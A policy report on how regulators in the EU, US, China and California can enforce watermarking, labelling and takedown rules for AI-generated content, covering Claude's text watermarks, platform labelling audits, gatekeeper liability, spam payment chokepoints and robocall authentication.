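In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August would mark its output from the first day. Text gets a watermark and media files get signed metadata. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that both apply worldwide, and Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* reports that Anthropic says it can't reliably limit the change to Europe. A European rule thus changed what people receive in countries whose legislatures never voted on it. This is the strongest form of the chokepoint argument, though users outside Europe might reasonably object.

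Many users objected. Nemecek and colleagues found four common complaints in the online discussion: the watermark made the output worse, especially code; it secretly identified users; it was too easy to remove to be useful; and nobody could escape it. The last two complaints contradict each other. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark got more than 10,000 bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected that AI companies treat words as interchangeable.

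A more practical complaint is that text people write themselves could get an AI mark if they use Claude to tidy it. Axios gave the example of a press release drafted by a person. Article 50(2) doesn't require a mark for grammar correction or translation, but a provider may find it simpler to mark everything than to work out which requests count as editing. The mark therefore shows only that Claude was involved. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key can only estimate the likelihood that a text was "partly written by Claude".

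### What outsiders can check

Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint about quality with the same public software and two open-weight (freely downloadable) models they had used in their detection tests. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and another without it from a different starting point. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much ordinary responses differ. An AI judge called most pairs a tie, and the marked answers' overall win rates were 50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other. Changing the starting point affected the prose at least as much as adding the watermark did.

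Another test used 364 programming problems. With the watermark, the share of programs that worked rose 0.4 percentage points on one model, which is within the noise, and fell 3.1 points on the other. So the most prominent complaint was mostly wrong about the public version of the method.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Claude, because users can't switch its watermark off. They also can't find out how strongly it is applied or whether Anthropic turns it off for predictable text. The complaint about surveillance is even harder to settle. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about the user, and the published method includes none. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matched, and outsiders would see no difference in the text. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove whether it does this.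 Nemecek and his co-authors consider the real failure to be this lack of verification, not the watermark.

They ask for five things, some of which European rules already provide in part.

| What Nemecek and colleagues ask for | Who could supply it | What European rules already provide |
|---|---|---|
| Matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score | The provider | Signatories give authorities access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request |
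| The watermark's settings, including when it switches off | The provider | Authorities can demand technical documentation |
| Audits of the secret keys and error rates, and a way to dispute a result | An accredited auditor | No accredited auditor; authorities can investigate for themselves |
| One agreed test for all watermarks | A standards body or the European Commission | Providers use their own benchmarks until a recognised test exists |
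| A common way to query every provider's detector | Providers together | Signatories must make detectors work together by 2 February 2027 |

Their argument is strongest for researchers and the public. A market surveillance authority is in a better position, because it can demand documents and source code that a university can't. For Claude, that authority is normally the AI Office, since Anthropic makes both the model and the product. The AI Office could ask for a few thousand matched outputs and repeat the quality test within days. It could also inspect how Anthropic assigns its keys, though it would need staff who understand what they are looking at.

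An authority should also publish what it finds. If it confirmed privately that the keys don't identify users, users would still have only Anthropic's word for it. If an agency lacks the staff, independent auditors could do some of this work, but someone would have to decide who pays them.

### Downloaded models, foreign firms and rewritten text

A marking rule aimed at providers doesn't reach someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. That person controls the software around the model and can leave the watermark out. As models get smaller, more people will be able to run them on their own computers.

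Still, running a model at home takes more effort than opening an app, and whoever offers the app is a provider. Developers can also make unmarked output less convenient by building the watermark into image generation itself, so that a user would have to remove it instead of just not adding it. Meta and academic researchers have worked on this, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could require such marks for the models it hosts. EU law encourages model developers to build in marks but does not require it. A regulator can expect marks on most of what ordinary users produce, but not on what a determined person produces with a downloaded model.

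Most providers are also outside Europe. Excluding the ten systems at Hugging Face, Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only 3 of the other 40 systems as having a provider in an EU country, although their appendix lists four, in Cyprus, France, Lithuania and Spain. Article 50(2) also binds providers outside the EU if they offer their systems there. But a national authority may find it very hard to collect a fine from a small app company in Vietnam or Pakistan that has no European office.

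The large foreign companies have more to lose, and the biggest American ones have signed the Code. The most promising way to reach small foreign companies is often through their suppliers. Many rent or download models from a few developers, who could require marks in their licences and cut off customers who remove the marks. Rijsbosch et al. wanted the law to treat a company that sells ready-to-use access to a model as a system provider. The European Commission doesn't go that far in its guidelines, which say that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so developers remain mostly free to choose whether to put this pressure on their customers.

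Even when the provider complies fully, a thorough rewrite removes a text watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges, though light editing usually leaves it detectable if the passage is long enough. Better technology is unlikely to solve this completely. Delbianco and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that no watermark can survive every attack by someone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality. Ordinary watermarks can still be useful, but no provider can honestly promise a permanent one, and regulators should not demand it.

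A marking rule is still worthwhile because most people have no reason to remove the mark. Someone who removes it to deceive buyers is still subject to the ban on deception, and proof of deliberate removal would help show intent. The greater danger is that people will start to assume unmarked text was written by a human. A detector may find no mark because a human wrote the text, another company's model generated it, the passage is too short or someone has rewritten it. Providers should have to disclose these possibilities whenever they report a negative result.

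### Harms the provider cannot see

The provider of an image generator can't tell from a request for "a surgeon holding a knee brace" whether the picture will appear in a training manual or in a fraudulent advertisement. This matters much more for labelling rules and bans on deception, which depend on what the publisher does with the picture, than for a marking rule, which applies in both cases.

Providers can account for context only crudely. The Code encourages them to offer a button that lets users add a visible label. They can also refuse certain requests, as a few systems in the 2025 audit did when asked for the picture of Trump. Unless the user had opted out, the nine systems with visible labels applied them to every image, including the harmless picture of the PhD student, rather than only to deepfakes. If an agency required all providers to do this, labels would become so common that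 people might stop noticing them.

In the United States, the same difficulty determined the outcome of the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. According to the FTC's September 2024 complaint, one feature let a user enter a few words and get a detailed customer review containing claims the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC didn't have to trace them to the shops where they appeared, because it accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, which can itself violate the ban on deception. It also called the service an unfair practice.

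The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, dissented, arguing that a tool with legitimate uses doesn't become illegal because some customers might misuse it. A person who had bought a product could use Rytr to draft an honest review. The majority thought the feature would probably be used mainly to produce fake ones. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

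In December 2025 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. No court had ruled on either view, because Rytr had settled. The law hasn't changed, and a later commission could revive the theory, but for now a US toolmaker has little reason to fear a case based only on what its customers might do.

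The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that a provider knew about the deception and helped with it, or advertised the tool for that purpose. It can also act when a provider lies about its own product, as it did with Workado's detector. If a company told customers that all its images carried a watermark and many didn't, the FTC could challenge that claim without proving anything about how people used the images. The FTC could therefore enforce public promises about marks, including those companies make to satisfy European law.

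In 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI and deception. An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. In such a statement, the agency explains to companies how it interprets a law it already enforces. The statement can't create a duty to mark images, and courts don't have to follow it.

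The FTC can still demand information from the largest providers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena isn't a finding that either company broke the law, and these subjects go well beyond output rules. But the FTC could use the same power to ask how often a watermark fails, or what a provider knew about customers using its system to deceive people.

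## Enforcing where outputs are published

A firm that uses an AI-generated picture of a surgeon to advertise knee braces knows what the picture is for, but the provider of the image generator does not. Any deception happens when the advertisement runs, and an agency that acts then can judge the finished advertisement. The agency can also act on pictures from a downloaded model that adds no watermark, because a labelling rule applies whichever software made them.

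Acting against the millions of publishers who decide what to say is different from acting against platforms, which mostly carry what others say. A few platforms reach most of the audience.

### What publishers owe in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires only people and firms that use AI professionally to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who regularly gains an economic benefit from an activity counts as a professional. The duties therefore cover an influencer with sponsors but not a teenager who posts deepfakes for fun.

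The label must reach people no later than when they first encounter the content. The provider's hidden watermark doesn't count, and neither does a notice buried in a menu or the terms of use. A publisher may use the platform's labelling button if the resulting label is clear. Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that doesn't spoil them. Advertisements sometimes qualify for this lighter treatment, though the European Commission rules it out for ads in which a realistic synthetic influencer simply tries out a sponsored product.

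The duty for text excludes most advertising copy, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning. The exemption for text that a person has reviewed requires at least a fact-check, and the European Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find. An investigator can look for those details in a minute. If a site publishes many AI-written health articles and names no one responsible for them, it is a good place to start asking whether a person reviewed the text.

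A company that hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the authority would have to pursue the agency instead. This gives companies a reason not to ask how their advertisements are made.

### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York's narrower law has, since 9 June 2026, required businesses that produce advertisements for goods or services to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know an advertisement contains. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that is intended to pass for a human performer but that viewers would not recognise as a particular real person. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. It exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's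 words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the work itself uses the figure in the same way.

As Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out, the duty to disclose depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone. That should make cases cheap to bring, because an investigator can ask for the performer's name and contract, and a firm that has neither can dispute little except whether it knew the performer was synthetic. Knowledge could still be hard to prove against a seller that bought a finished advertisement and asked no questions.

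The law gives private individuals no express right to sue, so enforcement probably falls to the state attorney general, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody yet knows how the state will count violations. For example, a seller that runs 100 unlabelled versions of one advertisement would owe $496,000 if each version counts as a violation. If the whole campaign counts as one violation, the seller would owe $1,000, an amount many firms would hardly notice.

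The law's requirements for media that carry advertisements are also unclear. The New York State Senate text exempts newspapers, television, streaming services and billboards. Reed Smith says that anyone who publishes or distributes an offending advertisement must remove or correct it within five days of receiving notice. The bill contains no such duty, so either a later amendment added it or the firm is mistaken. An agency should check the current statute before sending a platform such a notice.

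### Three advertisements

The rules give different answers for three versions of the knee brace advertisement.

| Advertisement | EU, Article 50(4) | New York | FTC's ban on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dragon wears the brace and flies over a city | No label | No label | No label |
| A realistic AI-made clip shows the brace steadying a knee under a heavy load | Label | Label only if an invented human performer appears | The claim must be true, and viewers may need to know that the test is simulated |
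| An invented customer tells her phone camera that the brace ended her pain | Label | Label | A label may not be enough |

The dragon is an easy case because nobody expects it to be real. The European Commission gives a similar example, a cheese advertisement in which mice argue in human language. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026), FTC commissioner Mark Meador made a similar comparison with film effects, and he expects the agency to decide such questions case by case. But if a realistic invented man rides the dragon, New York law probably requires a label for him. The law firm Reed Smith reads the law as covering even background performers.

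The demonstration needs a label in the EU because it could mislead people about how the product works. Even if the brace can take the load, the footage realistically shows a test that never happened, so the safer reading is that it needs a label. In the United States, the nearest precedent is a shaving cream commercial that appeared to show the product softening sandpaper. The advertiser had used a prop, and the Supreme Court agreed with the FTC that viewers weren't seeing what they thought they were, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising*. If the brace can't take the load, labeling the advertisement "AI-generated" won't make it lawful.

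The invented customer needs a label in both places. But a viewer could read "AI-generated" in small print and still believe that a real buyer had this experience. Loeb & Loeb wouldn't be surprised if the FTC decided that the ad was deceptive despite the label, though no case has directly addressed this question. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 also bans businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists. The firm's best course is to use a testimonial from a real customer.

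### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act is the clearest American output rule for platforms. It covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and requires them to remove intimate images published without the consent of the people shown, on request. The FTC has enforced this requirement since 19 May 2026. The act also makes publishing such images a crime, which the Justice Department prosecutes.

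A person who appears in an image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person shown didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. Each violation can cost the platform up to $53,088.

The removal duty covers real images as well as fakes, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that an AI system made the image. It mainly has to show that the request was valid, when it arrived, and when the platform removed the image. The FTC suggests that platforms give every request a number and send victims updates, which would also create the evidence for a case.

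So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. In May it reminded large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X of the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies offering AI image-manipulation tools that they appeared to lack a removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. The FTC's template for letters to "nudify" services, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, states that the letter isn't a formal finding of a violation. In September, the FTC asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No penalty against a platform appears to be public.

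Criminal enforcement has moved faster. An Ohio man who used AI-made nudes to harass at least six women pleaded guilty in April. Authorities have also brought another criminal case and obtained a warrant to seize two domains that published such images, Mondaq reports.

Before the removal duty took effect, Meador told CyberScoop that the FTC would have to wait for complaints before acting against a company such as xAI, whose Grok tool had produced sexual deepfakes of real people. The FTC does have to wait for complaints about missed deadlines, which outsiders can't see, but its staff can check whether a site has a request form by visiting it.

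### What the notices mean for staffing

There is no reliable public count of removal requests, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose platforms receive a million valid requests a year and miss the deadline for 1% of them. If every affected victim complained, the FTC would have 10,000 complaints. At two hours each, checking them would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about 11 people, not including any work on lawsuits. The platforms would need about 93 people to handle the million requests at ten minutes each.

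The Act leaves most of the work to the companies that host the images, and the FTC can reduce its own work further by grouping complaints by platform. If 500 of the 10,000 complaints concerned one platform, the FTC could seek up to $26.5 million in a single case. It could also demand that platform's request log and use a random sample of 385 entries to estimate what share of removals were late. This would catch delays that victims never reported.

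Enforcement is less efficient against hundreds of tiny sites that receive ten requests each, because every site needs its own investigation. Many will also have no American office or money to pay a penalty.

### Do platforms label AI posts?

EU law regulates platforms less directly on labels than American law does on intimate images. A platform that only carries other people's content isn't a deployer, so Article 50(4) doesn't bind it, although the European Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms, those with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. A regulator would therefore have to show that a platform's measures as a whole were inadequate, because one unlabelled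 deepfake is not a violation in itself.

Several groups have tested whether platforms label AI-made content. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. The same year, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed its origin, and it did so in a place where few viewers would look.

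Later tests found more labels. For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made over 200 items with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, for *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Labelled in the Indicator audit, March 2026 | Labelled in the Rijsbosch and colleagues test, September 2026 |
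|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Instagram's figure probably reflects some real improvement, but the tests used different tools, and Indicator found that even the device used for the upload affected the result. The September test was also small, with at most one image and one video from each tool. YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, but did not label the one OpenAI video it received in September. A platform's detection can get worse, so a regulator should repeat such tests rather than rely on a good result from six months ago.

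The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 September uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried AI signals that free tools could detect. These were the easy files to label, because nobody had tried to remove the signals. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts again, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's watermarks survived. A platform that deletes metadata undoes part of what the marking duty achieved and makes it harder for the next platform to label the same file.

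Platforms did worse on real posts. The researchers also collected 10,722 posts by searching for topics such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for a few terms about AI. They examined 500 of these by hand, using the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. Of the 400 posts found through topic searches, 43 contained deepfakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of those (33%). With so few deepfakes, chance alone means that the true rate for topic searches could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes among all 500 posts had a median of 160,000 views.

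Even this may be too favourable, because the reviewers counted content as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They also had to argue over many borderline cases, which suggests a regulator's staff would too. An agency could avoid that difficulty by uploading its own files, as in the September test, but this can't show how a platform handles content from people who strip the signals before uploading.

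### Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer goes further than the AI Act requires. It labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. By June it was identifying up to 75,000 of these tracks a day (*Dream machine*, 2026). By October the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

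AI tracks make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the plays, typically to collect royalties. This gives Deezer a financial reason to find AI tracks. A social network may not have that reason, because it earns money from whatever holds people's attention.

No agency could do this work by hand, because at five minutes per track, reviewing 90,000 tracks would take about 940 eight-hour shifts every day. Deezer can also limit a track's audience without deciding whether it breaks any law. But its method depends on software, and even a small error rate affects many musicians. If people also uploaded 90,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them (both invented figures), Deezer would mislabel 900 tracks a day and remove them from recommendations.

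### Publishers out of reach

Many publishers are too small, anonymous or distant to pursue. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told senators that overseas call centres "don't bat an eye" at the risk of civil enforcement, CyberScoop reports. Article 50(4) binds foreign publishers who direct deepfakes at Europeans, but fines against them are as hard to collect as fines against small foreign providers. The exemption for private use also excludes much of what people post on social media.

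Commercial publishers are easier to find than this suggests, because they have to take customers' money. An anonymous brace seller uses an advertising platform and a payment processor, and both keep records. Someone who posts fake war footage to mislead voters may need neither. For that footage, and for private posts that no law requires anyone to label, the platform may be the only party that can add a label or limit the audience.

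### Wrong removals and false labels

A platform that fears penalties will remove too much. Suppose it thinks a removal request has only a 5% chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every mistake at the maximum rate, keeping the post would cost the platform $2,654 on average. Even if the FTC caught only one mistake in a thousand, the average cost would be $2.65, which is probably more than the post earns. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no procedure for getting it back. A politician could exploit this to suppress an embarrassing but lawful picture.

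Defenders of the Act can reply that intimate images are a narrow category, that requests need a signature, and that a platform can restore a lawful picture later, whereas a victim can't recall an image that thousands of people have copied. These are good reasons to accept some wrongful removals, but not to ignore how often they happen. A regulator could ask platforms how many removals they reverse, and check a sample of removed posts for mistakes as well as a sample of posts that were removed late.

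False labels do less damage but may be more common, because platforms label far more posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a platform labels human-made work as AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube has since begun letting creators remove labels that came from its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as signed metadata. This is a sensible compromise, though dishonest creators can use it to remove correct labels too.

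### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits what American governments can make people say, including on labels. California ran into this limit with AB 2839, a 2024 law against deceptive AI-made content about elections. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label, which in a video had to be as large as the biggest text. Christopher Kohls sued after making a video that parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement and imitated her voice. The required label would have filled the screen in his video.

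In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that California had an interest in protecting elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to. He also struck down a companion law that month, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. His reasoning casts some doubt on Reed Smith's view that Section 230 probably wouldn't shield a platform that ignored a notice under New York's law. The Take It Down Act avoids this conflict because Congress passed it, though it could still face a First Amendment challenge.

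Laws that require labels on advertisements are easier to defend in court. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and doesn't impose an undue burden. "This person is AI-generated" is plainly factual. New York's law is also easier to defend because it exempts advertisements for expressive works and sets no minimum size for the label. It is harder to defend when the performer deceives nobody, such as an invented passer-by in the background, because it still requires a label. A state that wants a favourable first ruling should therefore bring a case about an invented customer who misled buyers.

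## Dividing enforcement between developers, platforms and publishers

An agency may be able to pursue three firms over the unlabelled picture of a surgeon with a knee brace: the provider of the image generator, the brace maker and the social network that ran the advertisement. A small agency rarely has the resources to bring all three cases. Legal scholars have studied the choice of whom to pursue since the 1980s, mostly for lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and regulators have faced it with spam and robocalls.

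### When to penalise someone for another's wrong

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise a party that could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor gained most from it. He called such a party a gatekeeper if it could disrupt the wrong by refusing to cooperate. For instance, an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts may stop a company from using them to sell shares.

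Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would rather deal with someone else.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

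Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients whose accountants start treating them as suspects.

The brace advertisement fails the first condition. The brace maker is identifiable and has money and a business to lose, so the agency can deter it directly without involving the social network. An anonymous account that posts fake war footage easily meets the condition. Deezer fails the second condition because fraudulent streams already give it a reason to find AI tracks. Any rule aimed at system providers is weakest on the third, since a determined user can switch to a downloaded model.

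Whether a platform meets the fourth condition depends on what it has to detect. Software can read signed metadata almost instantly, but nobody can tell from a video whether a brace relieves pain. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to supervise them. A platform can be a competent bouncer for marked files, but it would do badly as a chaperone for millions of advertisers. Zittrain makes a similar point about asking online services to judge whether users' statements are true.

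Badly designed liability can also discourage gatekeepers from checking content. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped responsibility for a defamatory newsletter because a court believed it couldn't screen what users uploaded. Four years later another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, largely because Prodigy did screen posts. Until Congress overrode the second decision, a company could reduce its risk by screening nothing. A labelling law that penalised platforms only for AI content they had noticed would create the same incentive, so the law should require them to check.

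Some scholars doubt that regulators can often justify gatekeeper liability. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), it is justified only if combining it with direct penalties deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives would, which is very hard to prove. Spam is one of the few cases where researchers have measured the results.

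### The banks behind spam

In 2010, much of the world's spam advertised pills, copied watches and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which of the companies behind a sale would be hardest for a spammer to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and placed over 100 orders. They used card records to identify the bank that had collected the money for 76 of the purchases.

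Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, with each seller weighted by how much spam advertised it rather than by revenue. Other stages were fairly concentrated too, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent web hosting for about $30 a month, while a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to set up and required fees and deposits. A stage with few companies is therefore a useful place to enforce rules only if wrongdoers can't quickly find a way to operate without those companies.

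Owners of the copied brands soon exploited this. They placed test orders, found out which bank received the money and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by attempting 676 orders from 40 sales networks over two years, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. The account named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened at the researchers' next order from the same network, compared with accounts that went out of use without a known complaint.

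| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies mostly led the networks to switch banks. These networks were no more likely to stop taking payments than networks whose accounts had closed for other reasons. But they lost sales while switching, and the old bank could keep a deposit that in many cases exceeded $1 million.

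Software sellers fared much worse, because one large manufacturer complained about every network and then about each new account. One participant in an online forum reported that all the software networks had closed. The table covers only 16 of these accounts, and the complaints probably weren't the only cause, because a Latvian bank that served several sellers collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. But the difference between the two campaigns fits what the sellers wrote. Occasional complaints raised their costs, while persistent ones convinced banks and payment companies that these customers weren't worth having.

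The surviving sellers adapted. Two software networks dropped the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their accounts. Pharmacies disguised sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card records, and by the end about 70% of their transactions carried a false category. Some demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also drove away customers. According to McCoy (2016), dishonest payment companies were by then sharing blacklists of suspected testers.

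An agency could use the same method against anyone who sells a prohibited AI service, such as fake reviews or nudes made from ordinary photographs. The FTC is already interested in payment companies. Its official Christopher Mufarrige said its consumer protection priorities include acting "upstream" against financial firms that ignore signs of fraud. The method would not work against a person who posts a fake of a politician for free.

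It also gives private companies a power that courts and agencies normally exercise with more safeguards. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo considers such arrangements promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design can leave the companies accountable to nobody. A legitimate pharmacy mistakenly cut off from card payments could go out of business before anyone reviewed the decision.

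### Signed phone calls

US robocall rules are closer to a marking rule, because they require carriers to attach a signature to each call. Callers could once make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, required large carriers to authenticate calls on their internet-based networks by June 2021. Most smaller carriers had to do so by June 2023.

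The carrier where a call begins adds a digital signature that records how much the carrier knows about the call's source. It may know that the customer has a right to use the number, only who the customer is, or only where the call entered its network. The recipient's carrier checks the signature. Older network equipment can't carry signatures, so some disappear on the way, much as image metadata does when a social network processes an upload.

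Many illegal calls start abroad, where the FCC can't easily reach the caller or the caller's phone company. It therefore regulates gateway carriers, the first US companies to receive a foreign call. Since June 2023 they have had to authenticate unsigned calls that display US numbers. They must also respond within 24 hours to requests to trace a call. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company missing from an FCC database, so the FCC can shut a carrier out of the network by removing it from the database, without suing any caller. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies.

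Annual robocall totals stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the total for the 12 months to June lower, at 48.7 billion, continuing the lowest 12-month level since November 2022. But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported over 4.35 billion calls in July, the most in a year.

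These totals come from a company that sells call blocking, and they include appointment reminders and other calls that people want. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of July's calls. YouMail's total fell slightly in 2025, but complaints rose about 26% nationally that year after years of decline, according to federal data in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* (Gephardt, 2026). Nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the rules. The figures are enough to rule out a dramatic fall in overall volume, but not to show that authentication failed.

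Signatures alone are likely to achieve little, partly because a scammer who can no longer invent a number can rent a real one, and the signature will then be valid. The FCC has also begun to restrict the supply of numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers, citing scam calls and espionage. AI marks have the same limit as signatures, since a properly marked video can still make false claims about a knee brace. But a signature does provide a trail to a company that the regulator can reach.

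### China and California

China and California each regulate system providers and platforms under a single scheme, so that a mark added by the provider leads to a notice on the platform.

| | China's labelling measures | California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System providers | Put a hidden label in file metadata, and a visible label on content that could mislead the public | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer users a visible one; provide a free detection tool |
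| App stores, licensees and model-hosting sites | App stores check a generative app's labelling before listing it | Licensees keep the hidden disclosure working; hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems without it |
| Platforms | Check uploads for hidden labels and tell viewers what they find | Read standard provenance data, show it to users and avoid removing it |
| People who post | Declare AI content | No duty under this act |
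| Dates | 1 September 2025 | Providers and licensees: 2 August 2026. Platforms and hosting sites: 1 January 2027 |

Chinese platforms have to distinguish three levels of confidence that content is AI-made. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform adds a notice saying so. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the notice says the content may be AI-made. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it can mark the content as suspected. This lets a platform act on weak evidence without presenting it as proof. A provider may give a user a file without a visible label on request, but it must first explain the user's own duty to label. It must then keep a record for at least six months, which helps investigators identify who received the file if it later causes trouble.

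It is hard to tell how strictly China enforces the labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead regulator, reported in June 2025 that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, but the measures had not yet taken effect and the campaign also targeted other abuses. The agency has far more power over platforms than most regulators elsewhere, so even if compliance is high, a country where companies can challenge a regulator's orders in court might not be able to match it.

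California's act covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it doesn't apply to text. Its most useful rule is that a provider licensing its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. EU law doesn't require developers to make their customers keep disclosures in this way.

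The penalty for providers is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court found one violation a day, a provider that ignored the act for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily pay. The duties on platforms with more than two million monthly users don't begin until next month. They apply only to provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, so platforms don't have to provide a notice for a file that arrives without such data.

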